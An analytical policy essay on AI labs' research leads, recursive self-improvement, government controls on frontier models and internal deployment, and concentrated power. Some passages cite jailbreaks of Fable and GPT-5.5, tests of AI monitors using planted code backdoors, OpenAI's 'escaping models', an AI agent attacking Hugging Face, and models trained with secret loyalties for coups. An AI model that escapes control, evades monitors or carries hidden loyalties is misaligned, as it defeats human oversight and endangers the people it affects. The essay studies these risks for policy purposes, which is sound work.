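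A lab also needs outside help to build better chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology or chip production. A lab could run the software loop on chips it already has, but it would need factories to speed up chip production, and the leading AI labs mostly depend on other companies for those. Yudkowsky guessed that someone who received a modern computer in 1950 couldn't use it to take over the world, because the computing industry relies on a supply chain of chip factories. He thought a machine that could make its own replacements would be far more dangerous, since its owner wouldn't need that supply chain.

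Hacking is a more worrying case, because it is mostly work with code and an agent can often tell immediately whether an attack has succeeded. A lab could therefore become far better than anyone else at breaking into computers without first learning to run a restaurant or develop a drug. Reed suggests that policymakers' growing focus on internal deployment may be misplaced, since he expects broad superintelligence to require wide use in the economy, but that reasoning may not apply to a narrower skill like hacking.

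In most other fields, a lab would have to turn its lead in AI research into a business or a partnership. Reed expects the labs to take over industries one at a time, learning each by working in it, whereas UberTool was supposed to improve in secret and then suddenly enter every industry. The labs would need customers, permits and equipment, so competitors and governments would have more time to respond than if all the progress happened inside a data centre.

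## When a research lead grows and whether it becomes decisive

A four-month lead can be a small advantage or an overwhelming one, depending on how much a lab can achieve in four months. Suppose a rival follows the same growth curve as the leader, four months behind. If capability doubles every four months, the leader always has twice the rival's capability. Capability here means something that can double, such as the amount of research a lab's AI systems can do in a month. It doesn't mean an ECI score, since a model that scores 160 isn't twice as capable as one that scores 80.

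Now suppose each doubling takes 20% less time than the last. The first takes four months, the second 3.2 and the third 2.56. The leader starts from 1 at month 0, and the rival starts from 1 at month 4:

| Month | Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 4.9 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 17 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 148 | 17 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 1,277 | 42 | 30 |

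The rival stays four months behind throughout, but the ratio grows because the leader completes more doublings in four months as time goes on. It completes one in the first four months and almost five between months 14 and 18.

In this example, *n* doublings take 20 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) months, which makes the ratio at month *t*:

((24 − *t*) / (20 − *t*))^3.1

If a leak at month 18 cut the rival's lag to two months, the ratio would fall from 30 to 8.6, its level at month 16.

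The example assumes that capability has no ceiling and that nothing else leaks to the rival. All its doubling times add up to 20 months, so capability would be infinite at month 20, and real growth would have to slow before then.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

The ratio grows in this example only because progress keeps speeding up. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, studied whether AI could keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. They call such an acceleration self-sustaining.

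Their model starts with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a lab needs less computing power to train an equally capable model. Past gains in efficiency directly affect how hard the next ones are to find. They also lead to more capable models, which can help with the research. The model expresses each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The acceleration is self-sustaining if:

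direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

With invented values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and progress slows unless the lab adds staff or chips. If AI became twice as useful for research, the last value would rise to 1.6 and the total to 1.2, and progress would speed up even without more staff or chips. A total of 1 keeps the doubling time constant. The example with shrinking doubling times needs a total of about 1.32, if efficiency and capability rise together.

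Cunningham and colleagues used the ECI to estimate how close AI is to this threshold. They calculated that the acceleration would sustain itself if each extra ECI point made AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimated a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At 14 points a year, a 9% gain per point would make research 3.3 times as productive after a year, and a 15% gain would make it 7.1 times as productive. The calculation is rough, and people often overestimate how much AI helps them. But the effect also appeared to be growing, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

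Seven weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Cunningham worked on both studies, so they aren't fully independent, but their results are compatible. If AI doubled the pace of progress once, with no further acceleration, capability in the two-developer example would double every two months instead of every four. A four-month lead would grow from a capability ratio of 2 to 4 and stay there.

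METR's finding still makes a self-sustaining acceleration more plausible than it seemed in September. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from it that each ECI point has recently been adding more to research productivity than before. Cunningham and colleagues put this contribution at 9%, though METR's finding doesn't establish that it has passed 15%. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

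In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez explains that METR looked beyond one-off causes because a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. But METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, according to the McCandlish statement in ETV Bharat.

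Even holding progress at twice its old pace requires AI to keep getting better at research, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI hasn't sped up the part of progress that comes from adding chips, so to double the overall pace, better algorithms have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes experiments as well as researchers' work. If the two matter equally, the researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.

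Researchers who work faster also use up the easier discoveries sooner. Cotra estimates that after several months at the new pace, they may need to work about ten times as fast as they would without AI. If AI stopped improving at research, progress would slow again as the remaining discoveries became harder to find.

### What can stop a lead from growing

Small changes to the two-developer example have large effects by month 18:

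| What happens | Leader's advantage at month 18 |
|---|---:|
| Only the leader speeds up, and the rival keeps doubling every four months | 113 |
| Both speed up, with the rival four months behind | 30 |
| Both speed up, but a leak then cuts the lag to two months | 8.6 |
| Both speed up, but the leader alone pauses for the last two months | 3.5 |
| Both speed up on the same dates | 2 |
| Each doubling takes 25% longer than the last | 1.5 |

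The leader gets furthest ahead, by a factor of 113, if only it has automated researchers. The factor falls to 30 if the rival builds equally good ones four months later. If the leader sells its automated researchers as soon as it has them, and the rival can use them just as well, both speed up at the same time and the factor stays at 2. The rival's lag then shrinks from four months to about two weeks, because it can make the same amount of progress much faster. This matches the earlier formula for shared research, in which giving everyone the tool removed the extra advantage.

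If returns diminish, each improvement is harder to find than the last, so doublings take longer and a four-month lead is worth less. The leader in the last row is only 1.5 times as capable by month 18. Cunningham and colleagues also expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the work until another part limits progress, as Amdahl's law predicts. The first lab to speed up that part has an advantage until its rival does the same.

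**Shared chip suppliers.** A lab with automated researchers still needs chips for their experiments. Pistillo and colleagues cite leading AI researchers who estimate that a lab employing the world's most brilliant people, but with a hundredth of today's computing power, would probably make less progress than labs do now. Nvidia and Google supply several competing labs, so a leader can't easily increase its computing power while its rivals' stays the same, unless it has the money to outbid them. Cunningham and colleagues describe a slower feedback loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips. A lab that keeps its best systems to itself earns less this way, unless it can make money by using them.

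**Leakage.** Distillation and departing staff may let a rival gain on the leader gradually, but stealing the leader's weights could bring it level in a day. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American lab soon trained an AI better than human researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. A thief without enough chips would then fall behind again.

When progress is fast, a leader that pauses alone quickly loses much of its lead. In the example, a two-month pause cuts its advantage from 30 times to 3.5 times. If both developers pause for two months and then resume where they left off, the ratio stays the same, although the rival has two more months to copy the leader's work. A leader therefore has a reason to prefer a joint pause. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario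 Amodei, for a voluntary slowdown across the industry.

### Seventeen changes at the top

Epoch AI found that the top position on the ECI changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. This is good evidence that no lab had a lasting lead in publicly released models, because the top position would have changed much less often if one lab had been pulling steadily away.

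The top position among publicly released models can change hands often even if one lab is always ahead internally. Suppose lab A's best internal model is always 2 points better than lab B's, and both labs gain 14 points a year. Each lab releases its best model every four months, with B's releases falling halfway between A's. When A releases a model with a score of 150, B's best internal model scores 148. Two months later, B has gained 2.3 points and takes the top position by releasing a model with a score of 150.3. A's best internal model now scores 152.3, but A won't release its next model for another two months. Every release takes the top position from the other lab, so it changes hands six times a year.

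A lab that withholds models could be hiding a much larger lead than this. Epoch AI's count also ends in June 2026, before Anthropic finished training the three unreleased models in METR's assessment. Some of the 17 changes may be within the uncertainty of ECI scores, which is a few points.

Tests of released models also have limits. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A test can't show how far apart the best models are if they all score near the top.

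Anthropic may also have sped up without being ahead. Soon after Mythos appeared, Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and might simply have caught up. Mythos may also have benefited from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't repeat.

METR later ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. But according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

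### From a large lead to a decisive one

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that whether one project gains a decisive strategic advantage depends largely on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this "takeoff" lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else begins, but if it lasts decades, many projects will go through it together. He thought a takeoff of months or years could go either way.

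Bostrom also described a crossover point, after which an AI contributes more to its own improvement than people do. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to this point and another three to reach superintelligence. A rival that starts six months later and moves at the same pace will reach the crossover point at month 15, three months after the leader reaches superintelligence. During those three months, the rival's AI still depends mainly on people for its progress.

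The leader would then have to turn its lead into control. Bostrom thought it might disable competing projects and form a "singleton", a single authority with no effective rivals. He considered the objection that the United States did not take over the world when it alone had nuclear weapons. Governments may hold back because they fear failure or can't agree internally, but Bostrom argued that a superintelligent AI might be less constrained in these ways. His argument therefore requires both a large lead and someone, or the AI itself, willing and able to use it.

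In 2019 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a decisive advantage didn't require such a sudden takeoff. He drew on historical analogies, including the Industrial Revolution. Gradual progress involving many projects could still be fast enough for a short lead to mean a large gap in technology. At ten times the normal pace, a three-year lead would equal 30 years of ordinary progress. An army with today's equipment would have a large advantage over one with equipment from 30 years ago.

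In a 2021 review of the post, Kokotajlo said that one of its key arguments was flawed and offered an improved version. Any such argument must include a reason why the lead would still last three years after progress sped up. If the rival speeds up tenfold at the same time as the leader, it can cover the three-year gap in less than four months. The lead lasts the full three years only if the rival has to wait that long for its own acceleration. A leader could make the rival wait by keeping its automated researchers and methods to itself. Kokotajlo's conclusion is therefore more plausible if labs keep automated research in-house than if they sell it widely.

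Some AI companies also expect a lead to last. Pistillo and colleagues quote an expectation that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself" once models help build their successors. Such a lead could bring enormous profits without letting its owner dominate the world.

### Deterrence, factories and governments

Nuclear weapons make a decisive advantage harder to gain. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines can threaten devastating retaliation even if its AI is far worse than its opponent's. To remove that threat, the country with the better AI would have to find nearly all the submarines, intercept the missiles or disable the systems that control them. It would also have to be very confident that this would work the first time, because it couldn't run a realistic test without alerting the other side. An AI that is 30 times as productive at research doesn't automatically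 provide any of these abilities.

Rivals might also act before the leader got that far. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that countries could threaten to sabotage AI projects aimed at dominance, and so deter one another from attempting them. But deterrence depends on rivals noticing a project in time. If the leader keeps its best models secret, rivals may not know how capable those models are. And when a lead can grow from 8.6 times to 30 times in two months, a government that takes that long to decide will face a much stronger opponent than it did at the start.

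A superior design is of little military use until someone builds it in quantity. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, four years before the Soviet Union did, but the American stockpile held only about nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948. American physicists knew how to make atomic bombs long before the country had enough to win a war against a large opponent.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow AI capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. Like Reed, they think narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones did not. Hacking is still a more likely way to turn a narrow lead into real power, since it needs no factories. An attack that shut down a rival's data centres could also preserve the lead.

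A lab also operates under a government, which can inspect its offices, cut off its electricity, restrict its exports or take control of it. Its data centres are large buildings at known addresses. An AI company is therefore unlikely to dominate the world while its own government is able and willing to stop it. But the government's power over the lab shifts the danger to the government as much as it reduces it, because a government that took over the leading lab would combine the AI lead with an army, intelligence services and factories. Insiders might also use the systems to seize power before the government reacted.

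These objections make a decisive advantage less likely for any given size of lead, but they don't establish how small a lead must be to be safe. The lead needed for a decisive advantage depends on what the AI is good at, what its owner already controls and how soon others notice. A country with nuclear weapons and a strong industrial base would need a smaller AI lead than a start-up would.

### Several labs that each keep their best systems

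A world in which every lab withholds its best systems can still have several powers. Suppose three labs keep their automated researchers to themselves. The second lab is one month behind the first, and the third is two months behind. Everyone else relies on released models and is six months behind:

| Developer | Lag behind the leader | Leader's advantage if capability doubles every four months | Leader's advantage at month 18 if each doubling takes 20% less time |
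|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Second lab | 1 month | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Third lab | 2 months | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| Everyone else | 6 months | 2.8 | 74 |

With a constant doubling time, the second and third labs together have about 1.5 times the leader's capability. They could limit what the leader does by working together, or by each backing a different government or group of customers. They could do this without selling their automated researchers, as long as they can build similar systems at about the same time.

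Acceleration makes this balance fragile. By month 18 in the accelerating case, the second and third labs together have only 40% of the leader's capability, though they are no further behind in time. The outcome could still be multipolar, because the labs might have different strengths or the protection of nuclear-armed states. But a gap of a few weeks, which barely matters at today's pace, would begin to affect who could resist whom.

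Everyone else is in a weaker position in both cases. If a government depends on released models, three companies might each be able to outperform its own experts, and none of them might be willing to sell it the system it needs to keep up. Competition among the three would limit what each could do to the others, but it wouldn't necessarily protect people outside the labs, since the three might agree on a policy that benefited them all.

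The labs would also have to guess at one another's strength, because each would see only its rivals' releases and announcements. A lab that was slightly ahead might believe it was behind and cut short its safety testing to catch up. The labs could reduce this uncertainty by letting a trusted evaluator compare their internal models. They could then learn how close they were without revealing their methods.

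## Government controls on the spread and internal use of frontier models

A government can influence who gets an automated researcher by controlling the model's weights, remote access to the model, the know-how behind it, and its use inside the company that built it. Most controls so far cover weights and access. Rules on internal use are newer and depend heavily on what the labs report.

### What a rule can reach

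Model weights are a file, so a government can require a licence to send them abroad, as it does for other sensitive technology. Such a rule can deter large companies, which have a lot to lose by breaking it, but it won't stop thieves. A developer also can't take back weights it has published. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Two likely chokepoints are the moment before publication and the supply of chips that large models need.

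Remote access is easier to end because the seller can cut a customer off, but blocking only some customers is harder. Chinese developers have already reached Claude through resellers with false identities. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that honest companies can also break a rule by accident, because their software may automatically send a foreign employee's request to a restricted model.

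Under US export law, sharing controlled technical know-how with a foreign national can count as an export, known as a deemed export, even if both people are in California. Prosecutors can charge someone who takes documents, as they did with a former Google engineer. But the export rules generally exempt published research, and they cannot make departing staff forget what they know.

When a lab uses its own model, nothing has to cross a border and no customer sees what happens. A government therefore has to learn about internal use from inspectors, whistleblowers or the lab's own reports. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* contrasts internal AI use with nuclear power, where US government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time. A lab could avoid a rule on internal use by describing the work as research, or by leaving a system out of its reports.

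### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration tried to control the spread of model weights worldwide in January 2025, a few days before it left office. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, roughly five times the estimated total for GPT-4. The rule also covered advanced chips. It eased the requirements for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries, limited chip exports to most other countries, and aimed to keep both chips and weights out of countries such as China.

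The framework exempted open weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since requiring a licence for them would protect little if foreigners could download something better. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models as open ones improved.

The framework applied to copies of the weights, not to ordinary paid access, so a lab could have kept the model on its own computers and continued selling a research service to most of the world.

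Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before that, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and told officials not to enforce it. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with countries in its second tier. The administration promised a replacement, and Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed several possibilities, including a stricter worldwide licensing system without tiers and controls aimed at places where smugglers obtain chips. Since the original framework barely operated, it provides no evidence about whether licensing weights would have slowed their spread.

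### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop every foreign national from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States and covered the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers because it saw no other way to be sure of complying immediately. Mondaq's analysis describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

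The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a possible jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, which mainly involved asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the method had exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The government said a trusted partner had found the jailbreak, and CNN identified the partner as Amazon, an Anthropic investor, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

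On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5, the stronger model, for selected American companies and agencies, though it lacks some of Fable's safeguards. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Neither side described any technical changes, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic fixed a serious problem or persuaded officials that there wasn't one.

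Investors and technology executives warned that the shutdown gave Chinese open-weight developers time to catch up, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*. The shutdown lasted 18 days, or about 15% of a four-month lead. But the order stopped Anthropic's sales, not its research, so the company may have lost much less than 18 days of progress. Competitors also couldn't distil Fable while it was off the market.

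### Federal controls in December 2026

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of powerful models. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency had 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities. They would also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

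*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials finished the framework by their August deadline, but that the White House refused to disclose its contents or who had seen it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and couldn't establish whether it prevents labs from sharing models with other governments. The answer matters to the UK's AISI, which tests American models before release.

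People familiar with the White House guidelines described some of the terms to The Wall Street Journal. The review covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). It would probably affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or SpaceX. It would apparently not cover a model that was exceptionally good at AI research but ordinary at hacking.

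The order says it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government has created a licence anyway, because labs have seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI had planned a general release of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it launched the model on 26 June to a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI had complied without a legal order but warned that such oversight should not become the long-term default.

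In September the administration added another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and audits. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. They met officials on 3 December and agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, including ones that stop models from entering computer systems unexpectedly. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) notes that even voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, including for companies that didn't sign.

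These arrangements may change soon. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and that incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies. Members of both parties also want stricter controls on chip exports in the year-end defence bill.

### Proposed limits on open weights

American open-weight models are exempt from the federal review, however capable they are. This exemption matters less while open models trail closed ones, because officials will usually have tested a closed model with similar abilities first. On AISI's estimates for hacking, officials would have had about four to seven months' warning, but they would still need a way to act on it before someone published the weights.

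Officials are more worried about Chinese open-weight models. The administration has considered making American companies disclose on their websites that they use these models, according to the Reuters report in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also threatened sanctions against Chinese developers found to have stolen American technology through distillation. When Reuters reported the plan in November, the government had not restricted the models themselves.

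Businesses have a financial reason to oppose restrictions on open-weight models. The Business Software Alliance asked lawmakers to protect access to these models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2 December 2026).

A licence to publish weights might also face a constitutional challenge. It is unclear whether weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. In American law, these usually include clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court. An unpublished framework offers developers little of this protection.

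### Laws on internal use

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put their main duties on large developers. In the EU, duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Code of Practice gives companies a way to meet them. All three systems require more information about a model that a company releases than about one it only uses itself:

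| Law | At or before release | Internal use | Serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Public report on the model and its risks | Confidential risk summary, usually every three months | Report within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Public report on the model and its risks | Confidential risk summary, usually every three months | Report within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and Code | Detailed report to the EU's AI Office | High-level safety framework, if the Act applies | Report throughout the model's life |

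In California and New York, some duties apply when a company "extensively" uses a model internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, which compared the laws as of January 2026, points out that neither law defines the word. A lab could let one research team use a new model for weeks and argue that this wasn't yet extensive use. New York requires developers to register, which helps officials identify the companies but not their internal systems. Neither state can independently verify what the companies report.

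Internal systems can also change between reports, and neither state law defines which changes require an earlier update. If Anthropic's progress is now twice as fast, one quarterly summary covers as much progress as two would have before.

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) concludes that it remains an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers purely internal models. Article 2(1) applies to companies that put an AI system into service, which can include using it themselves. But Article 2(6) exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service.

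A lab could say that an automated researcher is exempt because it only does research. A regulator could answer that research to build the next commercial product isn't solely scientific, and that a system running thousands of experiments a day is already in service. If the lab also sells the model, the Code requires the lab's report to describe how it uses the model to develop other models. The model might therefore face closer scrutiny after the lab starts selling it than before.

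A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has a similar weakness. Officials could demand a company's code, data and weights, but they could enforce the law only when the company released a system. They would also have to know which company to investigate. Two other federal bills would grant emergency powers, the FRONTIER Act to the commerce secretary and the AI Kill Switch Act to the homeland security secretary. Neither secretary could use them well without knowing what the labs were running.

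### Proposed disclosures

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes questions for labs about models that do important internal work, including models that outsiders can also use. Labs would disclose how their internal models differ from public ones and what share of internal computing goes to each. They would also report how long agents work without human direction, how many changes to the training process an expert reviews, and which uses the company forbids.

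Some of these answers could help a competitor. News that a lab had moved many of its chips to automated research might also push its rivals to do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest publishing summaries and giving the details only to regulators or trusted evaluators. Labs would report benchmark scores after each major internal update, or at least every 90 days, even if they never released the model.

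Outsiders with access to a lab's systems can find problems that a written report would miss. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research proposed a reporting standard that focuses on what people still control. Under one of its measures, a lab would secretly plant flaws in its agents' work, such as backdoors in code, and count how many got past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security runs a similar test, adding fake weapons to X-ray images to see whether staff notice them. Labs already test their AI monitors this way, but none has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

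Another measure is the time from an agent's harmful action to a person stopping it. In one OpenAI incident, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Responding to a large incident could take much longer. If monitors flagged 5,000 transcripts and people could review only 50 a week, reviewing them all would take 100 weeks.

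Labs would also report how much computing power agents can use without human approval, and which decisions only people may make, such as starting a large training run or deploying a model internally. To check that people were really deciding, a lab would slip flawed proposals into the agents' requests and count how many the staff rejected. Officials would learn more from these measures than from the number of agents or the amount of code they write. However, a lab would have to run the tests honestly, and reviewers may be more careful if they suspect a test. Pistillo and colleagues want independent examiners to check the results.

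They propose that the US government's testing centre, now called CAISSI, develop the standard, but it may struggle to. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said the White House had recently asked its staff to report to the White House informally. At October's rate of use and list prices, a year of tokens for 17 median OpenAI researchers would cost slightly more than the centre's annual budget.

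### How limits on release favour internal use

When a government delays a release, the lab can usually keep using the model. According to Anthropic, the June order let its American staff keep working with Fable and Mythos while every customer lost access. The government's request to OpenAI concerned who outside the company could use GPT-5.6. Both restrictions extended the period when only the lab and a few approved partners could benefit from the models.

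Suppose a lab normally uses a new model for three months before selling it, and a government review adds a fourth month. If the lab's research capability doubles every four months, the extra month multiplies its advantage over those waiting for the release by 2^(1/4), or about 1.19. The review adds no delay if the lab can complete it alongside its own safety tests. But a longer or less predictable review gives the lab more time with exclusive use of the model, even if it would rather sell.

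Restrictions can also change how a lab uses its chips. The lab in the earlier example kept nine million chip-hours a month for research because it could sell each additional hour for a profit of $4. If a ban on some customers cut that profit to $2, the lab would keep 11 million hours, since the tenth and eleventh million are worth $3 and $2 an hour in research. A real lab might instead use those hours to serve an older model to customers, as Anthropic could with Opus 4.8 while Fable was unavailable.

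The laws on internal use do little to offset this. In California, a lab that postpones a release also postpones the public report that would accompany it, and officials receive only periodic confidential summaries in the meantime. Legislators could reduce this effect by requiring the full report when a lab starts using a model widely, whether or not the lab plans to sell it.

Export controls can also restrict internal use. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and a lab with many foreign researchers could lose much of its research capacity under a long ban. But such a ban applies by nationality, regardless of how dangerous the internal work is, so an American employee could still have 1,000 agents train the next model.

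No leading lab has said it kept a model in-house permanently because of government controls, and the delays in June and July lasted only weeks. The labs also need revenue to pay for their computing. For now, the controls are more likely to delay releases than to end sales.

### Security and concentrated control

The main security argument for limits is that a government can't easily undo the spread of a dangerous model. In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that governments will not accept assurances that jailbreaks should be rare or that copying a model would take time. The safeguards that satisfied officials in Fable's case would not work for an open-weight model, because users could train them out. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Limits on automated researchers could also stop a hostile government from using an American model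 to speed up its own AI programme. Even a few months' delay could matter if an early lead in research makes further progress faster.

A government that limits everyone else's access can end up controlling the technology itself. Leicht thinks such control could last, because advanced AI depends on chips and large data centres that a state can monitor. The state could also use the best AI to watch its competitors and stay ahead of them. Governments had no such means of controlling the printing press, which spread partly because they were too weak to stop it. If Leicht is right, rules meant to prevent one lab from gaining a decisive advantage could help one government gain it instead.

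Secrecy makes abuse harder to detect. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of a president letting one party's national committee use a new model before an election while denying it to the other party's. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving a rival's in which his family had invested. A published standard wouldn't rule out such favouritism, but the excluded company could cite it in court.

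Many critics of the current system still want the government to be able to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic supports such a power if a law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps the option for Congress to overturn the decision. Leicht would divide control between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between the government and independent organisations. Each of these safeguards would slow the government down, which is a real drawback if a model is already causing harm. Emergency powers that expire after a few weeks could reduce the delay.

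The leading labs want an exemption from competition law so they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting it on the condition that they release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. This would give outsiders a steadier supply of American models to build on. The labs would probably still keep their best automated researchers, because they would only have to release models that are safe to publish and don't expose their most valuable technology.

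## Safety with a few labs or with many

If a lab refuses to sell its automated researcher, customers can't misuse it, but outsiders can't test it either, and the lab's own staff have a tool that nobody else has. Whether a few labs or many organisations should hold such systems therefore depends on which of these dangers is most serious.

### Misuse by customers

Wider access makes misuse by customers worse. A general-purpose model can help with a crime for the same reason it can help with ordinary work. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a Fast AI essay, compares building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that can't send a blackmail threat. Developers therefore sell a restricted service instead of the full model.

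Determined users can get around the restrictions, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with GPT-5.5 in six hours. Open-weight models are even harder to protect. The Manhattan Institute reports that independent testers found Chinese open-weight models far easier to jailbreak than American ones, and anyone who downloads a model can train its safeguards away.

But attackers' targets need strong models too. When an AI agent attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, in July 2026, the company turned to Chinese open-source AI because the guardrails on American models hindered its defence (earlier Fortune report, linked in Gioino (2026), *'We can't trust them completely'*). This is only one case, but it shows that a safeguard can block a victim as well as an attacker. Trusted access can help if the lab has vetted the victim before the attack begins.

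### Seizure of power by insiders

The Fast AI essay also argues that a full model is vastly more powerful than any restricted service based on it. Tighter limits on customers therefore widen the gap between them and the people inside the lab. Researchers often test "helpful-only" versions, which lack the guardrails of public models. A malicious employee could use such a model to organise a large cyberattack, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

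In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examined how a small group might use AI to take over a country. Anyone attempting a coup today needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and others, who can refuse. AI systems that can do these people's jobs would weaken that check. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. A developer could train a secret loyalty into a model, which would behave normally until the person it served needed it. A few people with exclusive access to the best models could use them to plan, hack and design weapons while their opponents had nothing comparable.

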